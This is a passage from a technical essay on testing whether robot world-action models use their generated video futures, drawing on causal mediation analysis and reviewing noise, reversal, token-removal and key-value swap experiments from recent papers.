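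One can describe both remedies as path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for distinguishing direct influence from influence through another component. The experimenter replaces a component's output for one reader rather than for everything that reads it. Here, the action tokens read cache B while the future tokens still read cache A.

Future B was computed under the blue-plate instruction, so injecting it into run A also brings in any information it took from that instruction. If the arm then goes to the blue plate, the destination reached the actions through the future but originally came from the text.

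### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name causal mediation analysis. A cause may affect an outcome directly, or by changing a mediator that then affects the outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may act on the disease or alter the drug's effect.

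In the four-run design, the cause is the change of conditioning from run A to run B, the mediator is the generated future and the outcome is the action. Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the result of changing the cause while the mediator keeps the value it had before the change. The natural indirect effect is the result of leaving the cause as it was and giving the mediator the value it would have taken after the change. For a robot policy,

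$$\text{total}=a_{BB}-a_{AA},\qquad \text{direct}=a_{BA}-a_{AA},\qquad \text{indirect}=a_{AB}-a_{AA}.$$

The injection shares are therefore the direct and indirect effects, each divided by the total. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through the generated future. The instruction may still pass through many layers of the video expert before it reaches the actions through the cache.

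*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) also distinguishes two meanings of the mediator's share, which match injection and restoration. The indirect effect is the part that mediation explains by itself. The total effect minus the direct effect is the part that depends on mediation, because it would disappear if the mediator could not respond. In Pearl's example, a training programme raises the pass rate on an exam by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. The extra homework without the programme would raise the pass rate by only 3.5 points, but the programme would lose 14 of its 46 points if homework stayed at its old level. The gap is large because homework helps students in the programme much more, raising their pass rate from 40% to 80%, compared with 20% to 30% for other students. Similarly, in the first numerical example, the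 future explains 2 of the 10 centimetres by itself, but 4 of them depend on it.

An override measures a controlled direct effect. The experimenter sets the future to a chosen value $m$, such as noise, then changes the conditioning and measures the change in the action, $a(c_B,m)-a(c_A,m)$. This effect depends on $m$. Under the rule $6c+2f+2cf$, it is 6 centimetres with the old future and 8 with the new one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when she is given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives her aspirin in any case. Similarly, a policy that follows the rule $10cf$ has a natural direct effect of zero, but its controlled direct effect is not zero if the experimenter sets the future to the new one. A study that overrides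 the future with noise and a study that swaps it for another run's future can therefore get different results from the same network and both be correct.

The interaction can also be reported separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-way division by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. If run A's future is the reference, the rule $6c+2f+2cf$ gives 6 centimetres to the direct effect alone, 2 to mediation alone, 2 to mediation and interaction together, and zero to interaction without mediation. For the rule $10\max(c,f)$, the first three parts are 10, 10 and −10, and the third is negative because the inputs are redundant. This division seems the best way to report a four-run experiment, since it does not assign the interaction to one of the inputs without disclosing it.

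This analysis is much easier on neural networks than on patients, because an experimenter can rerun a policy with the same noise as often as they like. A doctor who treats a patient cannot also observe how that patient would have fared untreated, so medical studies need assumptions that they cannot fully test. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used reruns to study gender bias in language models, with individual neurons as the mediators. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later defined total, direct and indirect effects in terms of swaps, and the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organises much of the research on the inner workings of neural networks around the choice of mediator.

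### New information or extra computation?

Suppose a well-run experiment shows that the future has a large effect on the actions. It is tempting to conclude that the future told the policy something it did not know. But the future is $f=G(x,\epsilon_v)$, where $x$ is everything the policy is given, and the noise $\epsilon_v$ has nothing to do with the task. For the correct action $a^{*}$ this means

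$$p(a^{*}\mid x,f)=p(a^{*}\mid x).$$

Once we know the inputs, the generated future cannot tell us more about the correct action.

This applies to the policy as a whole, but the action part may receive less information than the whole policy does. In AIM, past images reach the action tokens only through the map tokens. In a two-stage system, the instruction may reach the action module only through the predicted frames. The frames then give the action module new information, but that information comes from an input the designers could have supplied directly.

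Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that every WAM behaves identically to some policy that generates no future. Let $h$ be the history available to the policy, including the instruction. The integral that Yuan and colleagues give for a WAM averages over its possible futures, which yields an ordinary policy $\bar\pi(a\mid h)$ that generates none. From any history, the two policies choose each action with the same probability, so they reach the same next histories with the same probabilities and, by induction, behave identically over a whole task. Conversely, any direct policy is equivalent to a WAM that always generates the same future and ignores it. Determining whether a robot's policy uses a generated future therefore requires intervening inside the network, because the robot's movements alone cannot show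 this over any number of trials.

Recorded futures, by contrast, do contain extra information in training. If half the demonstrators chose each plate and nothing in the history indicates which, the next frames show it. Yu measures the gain as the fall in uncertainty about the action once the recorded future is known, $\mathrm{H}(a\mid h)-\mathrm{H}(a\mid h,f)$, which is never negative. When the robot acts, the policy has to predict the future, so the easier action problem comes with prediction errors.

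Yu also proves that a WAM and a direct policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations would learn the same distribution of actions. The proof assumes that both receive the same inputs, that training finds the best possible solution, that the networks can represent it, and that the WAM samples its futures as it learned them. Real networks do not meet these conditions, and Yu accepts that a WAM could have an advantage when parameters, memory or computing time are limited. A generated future could help in the way that writing out intermediate steps makes a product easier to find, even though the two numbers already determine it. For LingBot-VA's small action expert, a path to the plate might be hard to compute from features of the current image but easy once the video expert has roughly predicted the arm's motion.

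A future can also select one of several acceptable actions. Suppose the instruction is just "put the cup on a plate", and demonstrators choose the red plate 60% of the time and the blue one 40%. A WAM that samples a future and follows it will reproduce those proportions. In Yu's version of this example, a system that always takes the most probable future always performs the more common action. The policy's behaviour changes even though it has learned nothing new about the table. A network that outputs the average demonstrated movement would do worse than either system, because it would aim between the plates. If it first samples a future and then outputs the average movement for that future, it can commit to one plate. Many policies can do this without a future because their actions start from noise.

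Testing these two uses requires different pairs of runs. Runs that differ only in the video noise $\epsilon_v$ test selection, since that noise reaches the actions only through the future. When runs share the noise but differ in the instruction, injecting one run's future into the other tests whether the future carries the instruction's effect. A policy could fail the noise test and pass the instruction test, which would mean that its future carries the instruction's effect but the video noise does not affect its actions.

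### Combinations the network has never met

In training, the cache and the future come from the same demonstration. Pairing a cache for the blue plate with a future that shows the red plate is therefore new to the network, even though each input is familiar on its own. If the arm hesitates between the plates, this may be because the policy normally combines both inputs, or because it reacts badly to a contradiction that never arises in normal use.

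Combining parts of two normal network states can produce a state outside the normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by treating a network's normal states as the points on or inside a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real networks and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

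Combining the cache from one run with the future from another can put the policy in a state that doesn't occur in normal runs. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if the unusual state activates a pathway that is normally inactive. That pathway might produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, so false positives are possible as well as false negatives. For instance, an injected blue-plate future could send the arm to the blue plate by a route the policy never normally uses. Pairs of runs that differ only in the video noise avoid this problem because their caches are identical, so each hybrid is a run the policy could have produced by itself. Instruction swaps don't have this guarantee, so it helps to confirm the result over many pairs of scenes and with small changes as well as large ones.

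Overrides usually take the network further from normal conditions than swaps do, and the replacement value can change the result. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) tested which parts of the image influenced a WAM's action by replacing the world model's hidden states at one location after another. In the one case it illustrates, a person in the background appeared to be the most influential region when the replacement was a mean value, but the whole background appeared influential when the replacement was zeros. A single case cannot show how common this is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the method of corruption and the measure of its effect could both change the conclusions, although it tested only language models of up to 6 billion parameters.

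The choice of measure also matters for robots. Swapping an input may shift the gripper by two centimetres while the robot still places the cup on the plate, changing its actions but not its success rate.

### One step, or all of them

A policy reads the future at every step as it refines its actions, so the experimenter also has to decide at which steps to intervene. The denoising rule given earlier for latents shows why this matters. For a partly refined action $a^{(s)}$ with clean version $a_1$, it makes the direction from noise to clean action equal to $(a_1-a^{(s)})/(1-s)$. The last step covers the remaining distance $1-s$. If the network's current estimate of the clean action is $\hat a_1$, this step ends at

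$$a^{(s)}+(1-s)\,\frac{\hat a_1-a^{(s)}}{1-s}=\hat a_1.$$

The final action is thus whatever the network estimates at the last step. If the network computes that estimate afresh from the cache and the future each time, swapping the future at the last step alone has the full effect, and swapping it at all the earlier steps has none. If the network instead relies on the partly refined action, which by then already points towards one plate, a swap at the last step has almost no effect, and the early steps determine the outcome. A test at a single step would therefore give opposite results for these two policies, even though both may depend on the future to the same extent. Intervening at every step avoids this problem, and varying the number of steps at which the future is altered shows when the dependence arises. Tang and colleagues varied this number by reversing the order of the generated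 frames during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of denoising.

The same question arises over the course of a task. After the first hybrid chunk the arm is in a different place, so the next camera image, cache and future all differ. The four shares therefore describe one decision made from one observation, whereas a success rate depends on many decisions, over which small differences can grow. Yu shows that if the action distributions of two policies never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at any decision, their behaviour over $T$ decisions differs by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{T}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 50 decisions, this bound is about 39%. A carrier with a tiny share at each decision could still have a considerable effect on the success rate, though the bound does not establish that it will.

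### Attention weights are not effects

How much the action tokens attend to the cache and to the future is not enough to establish which one drives behaviour, though it would be much easier to measure. An attention weight is only the share of a token's value that enters an average at one layer. Suppose an action token gives 90% of its weight to camera tokens and 10% to future tokens, and only the future tokens' values differ between runs A and B. The whole difference in that average then comes from the tokens with 10% of the weight. Later layers may amplify or discard that difference, and we can't tell which from the weights.

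Attention weights can still suggest where to intervene. *Making Foresight Actionable* used its model's attention maps to see which regions the action part attended to, then altered hidden states to estimate which regions influenced the action. Probes have the same limitation as attention maps, since a probe can find the blue plate's position in a cache even if the action part never uses it.

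## Do actions change when the generated future is overridden?

Actions do change, but how much depends on what replaces the generated future. Tang and colleagues tested two policies that can use the generated future when choosing actions. Mixing noise into that future barely changed the actions, while swapping its two halves changed them by up to 14% and lowered the success rate by up to 32 percentage points. Tang and colleagues conclude that a generated future affects actions mainly through the order of its frames, and that its exact content matters little. The experiments are good evidence that these policies depend on their generated futures, but weaker evidence that order matters more than content.

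### Two matched pairs of policies

Before overriding anything, Tang and colleagues trained six policies that share Fast-WAM's architecture and training procedure but differ in how video and actions can influence each other. Two pairs isolate the route from the generated future to the actions:

- a joint policy, like DreamZero, and a policy whose video and actions never read each other
- a policy whose video and actions read each other, and one in which only the video reads the actions, as in GigaWorld-Policy.

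In each pair, only the policy named first can use the generated future when choosing actions. These policies beat their partners by 16.14 and 14.93 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus but did worse by 2.33 and 4.00 points on RoboCasa-GR1.

The comparison with the GigaWorld-Policy design is probably cleaner. In a joint design, the actions also feed into the video, so the joint policy may differ from the policy it is compared with in two information paths rather than one. But the two gains on LIBERO-Plus are so similar that the extra path probably made little difference there.

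Video prediction can also help a policy through training alone. In a separate experiment on a different base system, Tang and colleagues varied what the policies learned to predict. Adding video generation to ordinary imitation raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 77.96% to 81.22%, and by 13.32 points when the camera had moved. Their imitation objective predicts actions from only the observation and instruction, so this gain probably didn't require a future at test time. On RoboCasa-GR1, pure imitation did best. All four policies in the matched pairs learned to predict video, so this benefit should largely cancel when the policies in each pair are compared.

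Tang and colleagues also looked for the effect in DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings. They trained one policy with LingBot-VA's interleaved design and another whose video and actions never attend to each other, then compared each policy's predicted actions with the demonstrators' on held-out tasks. The interleaved policy's mean squared error was 0.0666, about 9% below the other's 0.0730. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus result, but neither policy was run on a robot in this test, and Tang and colleagues don't count the two designs as a matched pair.

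### Noise and reversal inside a trained policy

Separately trained policies have different weights, so Tang and colleagues next altered the generated future within each of the two policies that can read it. Both policies split this future into two slots, each holding the latents for a stretch of coming video.

To test whether the slots' content affects the actions, they mixed each slot with fixed noise at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, while preserving the mean and variance of every latent channel. To test whether the order matters, they swapped the two slots for some or all of the denoising steps. Neither override changed the latents of the current camera frame. The table shows the strongest version of each.

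| | RoboCasa-GR1 (in distribution) | LIBERO-Plus (out of distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of being able to read the future on success, in the matched pairs | −2.33 and −4.00 points | +16.14 and +14.93 points |
| Change in actions with half-strength noise | under 1% | under 1% |
| Change in success with half-strength noise | not substantial | not substantial |
| Change in actions with slots exchanged | 2.30–2.41% | 12.79–14.36% |
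| Fall in success with slots exchanged | 6.08–11.08 points | 24.24–32.37 points |

Tang and colleagues write the differences in success with a percent sign, but they are almost certainly percentage points, not relative changes. The same paper puts 79.84% "2.51%" above 77.33%, which is the difference in percentage points; the relative difference would be 3.2%. The RoboCasa-GR1 results also suggest percentage points. *Making Foresight Actionable* describes an evaluation on that benchmark with 50 trials of each of the 24 tasks, or 1,200 in total. The four differences in the RoboCasa-GR1 column match 28, 48, 73 and 133 trials out of 1,200, which would be an odd coincidence if they were relative changes.

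The changes in actions are measured on a different percentage scale from the changes in success, and the main text gives no formula for them. They are therefore more useful for comparing the overrides with each other than as absolute sizes. Because the override acts at every decision, small deviations can add up over a task, so a 2.3% change in actions is compatible with a fall in success of 6 to 11 points.

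The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for calling a world model actionable: its prediction must change what the system does, and the changed behaviour must beat a matched alternative that doesn't use the prediction. On RoboCasa-GR1, both policies meet only the first condition. They fail more often when the future is reversed, so they depend on it, but they do worse than counterparts that don't use one.

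Reversing the future also does more than cancel its benefit. On LIBERO-Plus, even the smaller drop from reversal (24.24 points) exceeds the larger gain from having a future (16.14 points). If both figures come from the same trials, a policy given a reversed future does at least 8 points worse than its counterpart with no future to read. The gap on RoboCasa-GR1 is also at least 8 points. Perhaps the policies follow the reversed future and are misled by it, or perhaps they never learned to act without a usable future. The unfamiliar input may also disrupt them in some other way.

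Tang and colleagues take the larger effects on LIBERO-Plus as a sign that policies depend more on the order of the generated future when conditions are unfamiliar. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in robot, tasks and training data. To separate these explanations, one could reverse the same policy's generated future on both ordinary LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. If the effect is just as large on ordinary LIBERO, unfamiliar conditions are not the cause.

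### Does order matter more than content?

Half-strength noise leaves much of the content in place. Let $z$ be a future latent, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, let $\epsilon$ be independent noise with the same mean and variance, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the noise. One way to mix them without changing the variance is

$$z'=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,z+\lambda\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2}},\qquad \mathrm{corr}(z',z)=\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2}}.$$

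At strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, the mixed latent's correlation with the original is 0.99, 0.95 and 0.71, respectively. Mixing with weights $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda}$ instead also gives 0.71 at a strength of 0.50.

Attention can recover even more, because it averages over tokens. If an action token averages 25 latents with independent noise, the noise shrinks to a fifth of its size, while anything the latents have in common remains. A fact such as "the arm ends up over the red plate" probably affects many latents and could easily survive half-strength noise. The test is better evidence that the policies don't need fine detail.

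Noisy futures are also familiar to these networks. A joint policy learns to choose actions while its future is still partly noise, so it has practice at ignoring noise. Some developers add more on purpose. *UniWAM* (2026) presents a policy that combines a vision-language model, a video generator and an action predictor. In the last stage of training, the developers alter the noisy future latents $Z$ in half of the examples:

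$$\tilde Z=s\,Z+(1-s)\,\epsilon,\qquad s\sim\mathcal U(0.5,\,1).$$

Li and colleagues used the same range and frequency for LingBot-VA. The current frame stays clean, and the network receives the same noise-level label as before, with no indication of the extra noise. According to *UniWAM*, the extra noise is meant to keep actions from depending too much on nearly clean futures, which are sometimes unreliable when the robot acts.

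This rationale assumes that actions can depend heavily on precise content, whereas Tang and colleagues found policies that tolerate having that content corrupted. Both could be right, since the networks and their training differ. But a policy trained as in *UniWAM* should pass a half-strength noise test however much or little it uses its future.

The reversal test has a different problem because swapping the slots also changes the content at each position. This matters if particular actions attend to particular stretches of the future. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse-WAM* that, in two NVIDIA models that refine video and actions together, each future frame receives attention mainly from the actions for the same stretch of time. If the policies in the reversal test work this way, the early actions receive latents for the later stretch, and the later actions receive latents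 for the earlier one. The actions may then change because each attends to coherent content from the wrong stretch, rather than because the policy represents order as such.

Two slots can be reordered in only one way. One could learn more by filling both slots with the latents for the earlier stretch. If each action depends on the content of its own slot, this should mainly change the later actions. If the policy instead compares the slots to work out a direction of motion, the early actions should change too.

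Exchanging the slots reverses the order of the clips they describe, but each clip still runs forwards. This is because the policies build on Fast-WAM, which uses latents from a video autoencoder, and Tang and colleagues note that such an autoencoder encodes several frames together. In the reversed future, the scene therefore jumps from the present to the later clip and then back to the earlier one. No demonstration contains such a jump, so part of the damage could come from an input unlike any in the network's training data.

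Another experiment by Tang and colleagues makes this explanation more credible. They compared five kinds of latent that encode several frames together with three that encode each frame separately, replacing the current frame, the history frame or both with earlier frames from the same recording. The mismatch harmed policies much more when their latents combined frames. The reversal tests used latents that combine frames, so repeating them with separately encoded frames would show how much of the harm comes from the encoding.

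Most of a tabletop scene stays still, so the latents for two neighbouring stretches are probably very similar, and swapping them may change the input less than half-strength noise does. If so, the policies respond to what the change implies about motion rather than to its size. It seems reasonable to conclude, as Tang and colleagues do, that the policies read motion from their generated futures. But a swap changes both when the arm moves and where it should be at a given moment, so it can't show that the destination doesn't matter.

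### Removing part of the future

Xie and colleagues designed a method to speed up joint WAMs without retraining, and it also tests how much of the generated future the actions need. At the first denoising step, the network processes every future token, and the method records where the action tokens attend. At later steps, the network processes only a chosen subset of the future tokens, along with all the observation and action tokens. The method still updates the omitted latents, but only in the direction the network computed at the first step, and the action tokens can no longer attend to them.

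Some tokens in the subset come from the places in each future frame that receive the most attention from the matching actions, often where the gripper meets an object. The others occupy the same positions in every frame and preserve the surroundings.

FastWAM-Joint, a version of Fast-WAM that refines video and actions together, succeeded in 98.75% of 2,000 LIBERO trials when it used the full future. Removing a selected 42.9% of the future tokens reduced success only to 98.45%. When Xie and colleagues removed the same number of tokens at random, success fell to 96.30%, which is 43 more failures than with selective removal. Most of the extra failures came in the long tasks, where success was 92.4% with random removal and 97.2% with selective removal. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so it matters which parts of the future remain, which is hard to reconcile with a strong claim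 that content doesn't matter.

Cosmos 3 Nano, one of the NVIDIA models, showed a similar pattern on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. Its success rate was 36.75% with the full future, 35.5% with about half of its tokens, chosen by attention, and 31.7% with the same number chosen at random. When the method removed 69% of the tokens, success fell to 28.3%.

Unfamiliar conditions reveal more about the limits. On a subset of LIBERO-Plus with 560 trials, 80 of them for each type of change, FastWAM-Joint had these success rates:

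| Future tokens removed | All changes | Camera moved | Sensor noise | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.89% | 51.25% | 61.25% | 95.00% |
| 30.6% | 72.14% | 48.75% | 68.75% | 88.75% |
| 42.9% | 70.00% | 46.25% | 62.50% | 92.50% |
| 53.1% | 68.93% | 45.00% | 61.25% | 93.75% |
| 68.4% | 63.04% | 31.25% | 47.50% | 92.50% |

With 80 trials per type, differences of a few points mean little. The fall from 51.25% to 31.25% with a moved camera is more substantial, a difference of 16 trials. The policy seems to tolerate losing tokens until about half are gone. It then does worse mainly when the camera image is misleading or degraded, which is also when a prediction of the scene might help the action part most.

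However, removing future tokens changes more than what the actions read. The remaining future tokens can no longer attend to the missing ones, so the forecast may get worse. The attention weights that would have gone to the missing tokens also shift to those that remain. In addition, the first step always keeps all the tokens, so the actions attend to every future position once. The future is still pure noise at that point, so the actions read features computed in a single pass rather than a finished future. The results therefore show that the actions can do without much of the later refinement, but they don't show that the actions could do without features at those positions entirely.

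### Overriding one region of the scene

The overrides in *Making Foresight Actionable* test where in the image the influence comes from. The baseline policy runs the video generator Cosmos-Predict-2.5 once, with the current frame as input and pure noise at the future positions. Its action head then reads the generator's hidden states, so the overrides alter the features that this single pass computes for the future positions.

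For each test image, annotators marked the region where the hand meets the object. The researchers then replaced the hidden states in that region, or in a sample of the background, and measured how far the predicted actions moved. Their measure divides one effect by the other:

$$R=\frac{\Delta(\text{interaction region})}{\Delta(\text{background})}.$$

The baseline was compared with AGRA, a version also trained to bring the generator's features closer to those of DINOv2, an image encoder that tends to represent objects as coherent regions.

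| Replacement for the hidden states | Baseline | AGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
| Shuffled states | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| States exchanged with those outside the region | 8.36 | 10.19 |

Replacing the interaction region with mean values moved the baseline's actions about eight times as far as replacing the background did. Across the annotated samples, then, the baseline depends mainly on the region where the robot is working, although in the single case described earlier a person in the background seemed to matter most. When zeros are used instead of means, the ratio is only about 2, perhaps because zeros are so abnormal that they disrupt the action head wherever they appear.

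$R$ is about 1 whenever the two effects are roughly equal, whether both are large or both are tiny. The ratio of about 1 for shuffled states therefore does not mean that shuffling had no effect, and none of these ratios measures how strongly the actions depend on the predicted future overall. The hidden states also cover the current frame, so if the overrides included that frame's positions, they removed information about where the object is now as well as where it might go.

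AGRA succeeded in 80% of 50 real-robot trials with familiar objects, compared with 34% for the baseline. AGRA's ratios with mean values and exchanged states are only about a fifth higher than the baseline's. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in success rate comes from the action head depending more on the right region.

### From the actions to the predicted future

Both policies that Tang and colleagues altered refine video and actions in a loop. To interpret the results, we also need to know whether the actions influence the predicted future.

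*LiLa-WAM* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether overriding the predicted future changes the actions of a small policy that predicts visual features instead of video. The policy compresses the camera image into 64 tokens and processes them in one sequence with the noisy action tokens. Attention is unmasked, so the image and action tokens can attend to each other. A decoder used in training predicts the scene's features 32 steps later from the final states of the image tokens.

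Yang and colleagues changed the action tokens at different stages of denoising, either by adding noise or by replacing the whole action chunk with one from another trajectory. They then measured the cosine similarity between the features predicted before and after the change, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

Early in denoising, replacing the actions or adding noise had little effect, because the action tokens were still mostly noise. From about halfway, replacing the actions clearly lowered the similarity, to about 0.85 at the end, while adding noise lowered it only slightly. The policy's prediction therefore depends partly on the actions it is about to take, not just on the camera image.

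Letting the image tokens attend to the action tokens may also help the robot. When Yang and colleagues blocked this path, success on ten RoboTwin tasks fell from 70.0% to 64.8%. At 50 trials per task, that is 26 fewer successes out of 500, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The attention weights on this path were low throughout, yet replacing the actions still changed the prediction, so low weights did not mean the path had no effect.

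If the same feedback exists in the policies with reversed futures, the measured effects of the milder overrides may be too small. When an experimenter starts exchanging the slots only in the last quarter of denoising, the actions have already formed around the normal future and can help pull the overridden future back towards normal.

In *LiLa-WAM*, adding noise to the actions hardly changed the prediction, but replacing them with other realistic actions changed it more. Noise alone would therefore have understated how much the prediction depends on the actions. That experiment used a different network and tested how actions affect the prediction, not the reverse, but noise could hide a dependence on future content in the same way.

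### Inserting a different future

To test properly whether the future's content affects the actions, the experimenter could insert a future that is realistic and correctly ordered but shows the wrong outcome. Suppose that, given the camera image and the instruction, the policy should put the cup on the red plate. The experimenter could take a recording in which the arm starts from the same position but puts the cup on the blue plate, encode it as latents, and give the policy those latents in place of the future it generated.

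At each denoising step, the inserted latents should have the noise level the network normally receives at that step, with the same noise sample used throughout. The future then looks normal at every step, although it still contradicts the instruction. The arm should go to the red plate if only the order of the frames matters, and to the blue plate if the policy follows the content of the inserted future.

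A recorded future that ends at the red plate makes a good control. If inserting it lowers the success rate, the insertion procedure disturbs the policy. If the success rate rises, errors in the policy's own predictions were causing some of its failures. If the success rate stays the same, the policy's predictions may already be good enough, or the policy may not be using them. The blue-plate recording can help distinguish these two cases.

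The same test works for policies that generate a subgoal image or a written plan before they act. The experimenter would replace the subgoal image with a picture of the cup on the blue plate, or change "red" to "blue" in the plan, and leave the original instruction unchanged.

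## What happens when keys and values are exchanged or altered?

An experimenter can exchange or alter the keys and values that the action tokens read, instead of overriding the latents of a generated future. The most informative version would exchange either the conditioning cache or the generated future between two instructions or two scenes while holding the other fixed. Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a WAM with a pair of ordinary instructions. A 2026 study tested five models whose actions attend to the future. Restoring the future's keys and values removed 61 to 94% of an induced shift in the actions, but for other inputs the current frame carried 87 to 99% of the shift in three of the five models.

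Some related experiments alter the caches of video generators and of a WAM that generates no future. Others alter the internal states of VLAs and other WAMs. These experiments show that a cache can contain information missing from the frames it belongs to, and that a policy can fail when part of its cache is slightly out of date. None shows what a policy does when its cache contradicts its generated future.

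### The cup experiment with keys and values

LingBot-VA would suit this experiment because it does not update its predicted future while it refines the actions. As in the four-run design, the instruction would name the red plate in one run and the blue plate in the other. From each run the experimenter would save the keys and values of the instruction's text, the observed frames and the generated future, at every layer. The action tokens would then read a mixture from the two runs:

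| Text from run | Observed frames from run | Future from run | Plate if the text decides | Plate if the frames decide | Plate if the future decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Blue | Red | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Red | Blue | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Red | Red | Blue | Red | Red | Blue |

Both runs use the same camera image, so the observed frames' keys and values can differ only because of information their tokens received from the instruction. A second set of runs should start from the blue run and change one source at a time to red, to measure restoration as well as injection.

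*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) exchanges language models' cached keys and values between pairs of short texts that differ in a few facts. In its programming task, every value in the code is a single token, so corresponding tokens have the same positions in both texts. This suggests that when two of a policy's instructions differ in a word, such as "red" and "blue", the two words should take up the same number of tokens.

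The experimenter should also exchange the keys and values of every token in the sentence, not just those of the colour word. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examined instructions in which one field determines a language model's decision. The field's own keys and values accounted for less than 1% of the decision, and those of later tokens accounted for nearly all of it, because the later tokens already encoded what the field implied. A text encoder might similarly spread the plate's colour over the whole sentence.

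Besides exchanging a run's keys and values with its own, several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Exchanging keys and values between "put the cup on the red plate" and "place the cup on the red plate" should not change the destination.
- Exchanging futures between two runs with the same instruction but different video noise would show how much an exchange disturbs the arm even when the futures agree on the plate.
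- The experimenter should also vary which plate is on the left, since a policy might simply prefer one side.

A second pair of runs would keep the instruction and swap the plates' positions. Suppose the observed frames show the red plate on the left, while the future comes from a scene where it was on the right. If the arm goes right, the policy takes the plate's position from the future. If it goes left, the policy takes the position from the observed frames, though it could still use the future to determine which colour to look for. The same policy could therefore appear to follow the future in the instruction pair and the observed frames in the scene pair.

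The first decision of a task is the simplest to test, because the policy has no history yet. To measure success over a whole task, the experimenter would have to repeat both source runs from the latest camera image before each chunk and combine them again.

### A cache can hold more than its frames

This experiment saves keys and values rather than latents because identical frames can have different keys and values. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory*, studied this in streaming video generators, which produce a long video one block at a time. After finishing a block, the generator makes a separate pass to compute the keys and values that later blocks will read:

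$$KV_b=F\big(x_b;\{KV_j\}_{j\in R_b}\big).$$

Here $x_b$ is the finished latent of block $b$, and $R_b$ is the set of earlier blocks that the pass reads. Changing $R_b$ changes the stored keys and values even when $x_b$ and therefore the visible frames stay the same.

In one experiment, Jing and colleagues fixed the latents of 20 videos and built two caches from each video. The caches differed in a single pass, which read the video's opening frames for one cache and more recent frames for the other. The researchers then generated the next block from each cache with the same noise, and repeated this after adding more of the fixed blocks to both caches.

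| Blocks added since the altered pass | Relative difference between generated latents | Mean pixel difference (scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 0.017 | 0.8 |

By the last two rows, the altered block had left the cache, so the generator could no longer read it. The difference persisted because the generator had used the altered keys and values to compute those of later blocks. As a control, Jing and colleagues let each later pass read only its own block, which prevents this. The generated blocks were then identical at the three later points.

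The number of layers limits how far back this influence can reach. The first layer's keys and values depend only on the block itself, because the generator computes them before any attention takes place. The next layer's also depend on whatever the block read in the first layer. If each pass reads the $h$ preceding blocks, the keys and values of block $b$ at layer $\ell$, counting from zero, can depend only on

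$$x_{\max(0,\,b-h\ell)},\;\ldots,\;x_b.$$

With 30 layers and $h=1$, a block's influence should vanish after 29 further blocks. Jing and colleagues replaced one block's content and found that the difference was exactly zero from the thirtieth block onwards. LingBot-VA also has 30 layers and stores a history of frames and actions, so the keys and values of its latest camera frame may contain information from earlier frames. Exchanging those keys and values could therefore exchange some of the history too.

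The influence in the table becomes faint, and the last two rows show no clear change in average colour or brightness. Small differences can still add up when a generator continues from its own output. In 48-second videos from the same generator, excluding the opening frames from these passes throughout each video reduced the average change in colour saturation from 3.4% to 1.0%.

### Old scenery in new video

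Jing and colleagues kept the frames fixed and changed the contents of the frames' keys and values. In *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead changed which old keys and values the generator LongLive read after its prompt had changed. In one of their videos, a man holding a cup is on a city street when a new prompt moves him to an aquarium. LongLive tends to keep parts of the street.

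LongLive reads stored keys and values from the opening frames and from a window of recent frames. Zhou and colleagues replaced one or both sets with keys and values from a separate video of the new scene. They kept the new prompt, the earlier video and the noise the same. They then used a vision-language model to check whether three specified objects from the old scene were gone 6.7 seconds after the change.

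| Keys and values that LongLive reads | Videos without any of the three old objects |
|---|---|
| Original opening frames and recent frames | 0 of 32 |
| Opening frames replaced | 3 of 32 |
| Recent frames replaced | 20 of 32 |
| Both replaced | 31 of 32 |

The opening and recent frames in the cache carry overlapping information, so the share of the effect attributed to the recent frames depends on the test. When both parts are replaced, 31 videos clear. Injection, which replaces only the recent frames, clears 20 videos and gives those frames a 65% share. Restoration, which replaces the opening frames but keeps the original recent ones, stops 28 of the 31 from clearing and gives the recent frames a 90% share.

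Zhou and colleagues also recomputed the old frames' keys and values under the new prompt, but this did not clear the old objects from any of the 32 videos. The frames' visual content was therefore enough to keep the objects there, even without traces of the old prompt in the cache. In the cup experiment, exchanging the observed frames' keys and values between two instructions might likewise have little effect, since the frames would show the same table under both instructions.

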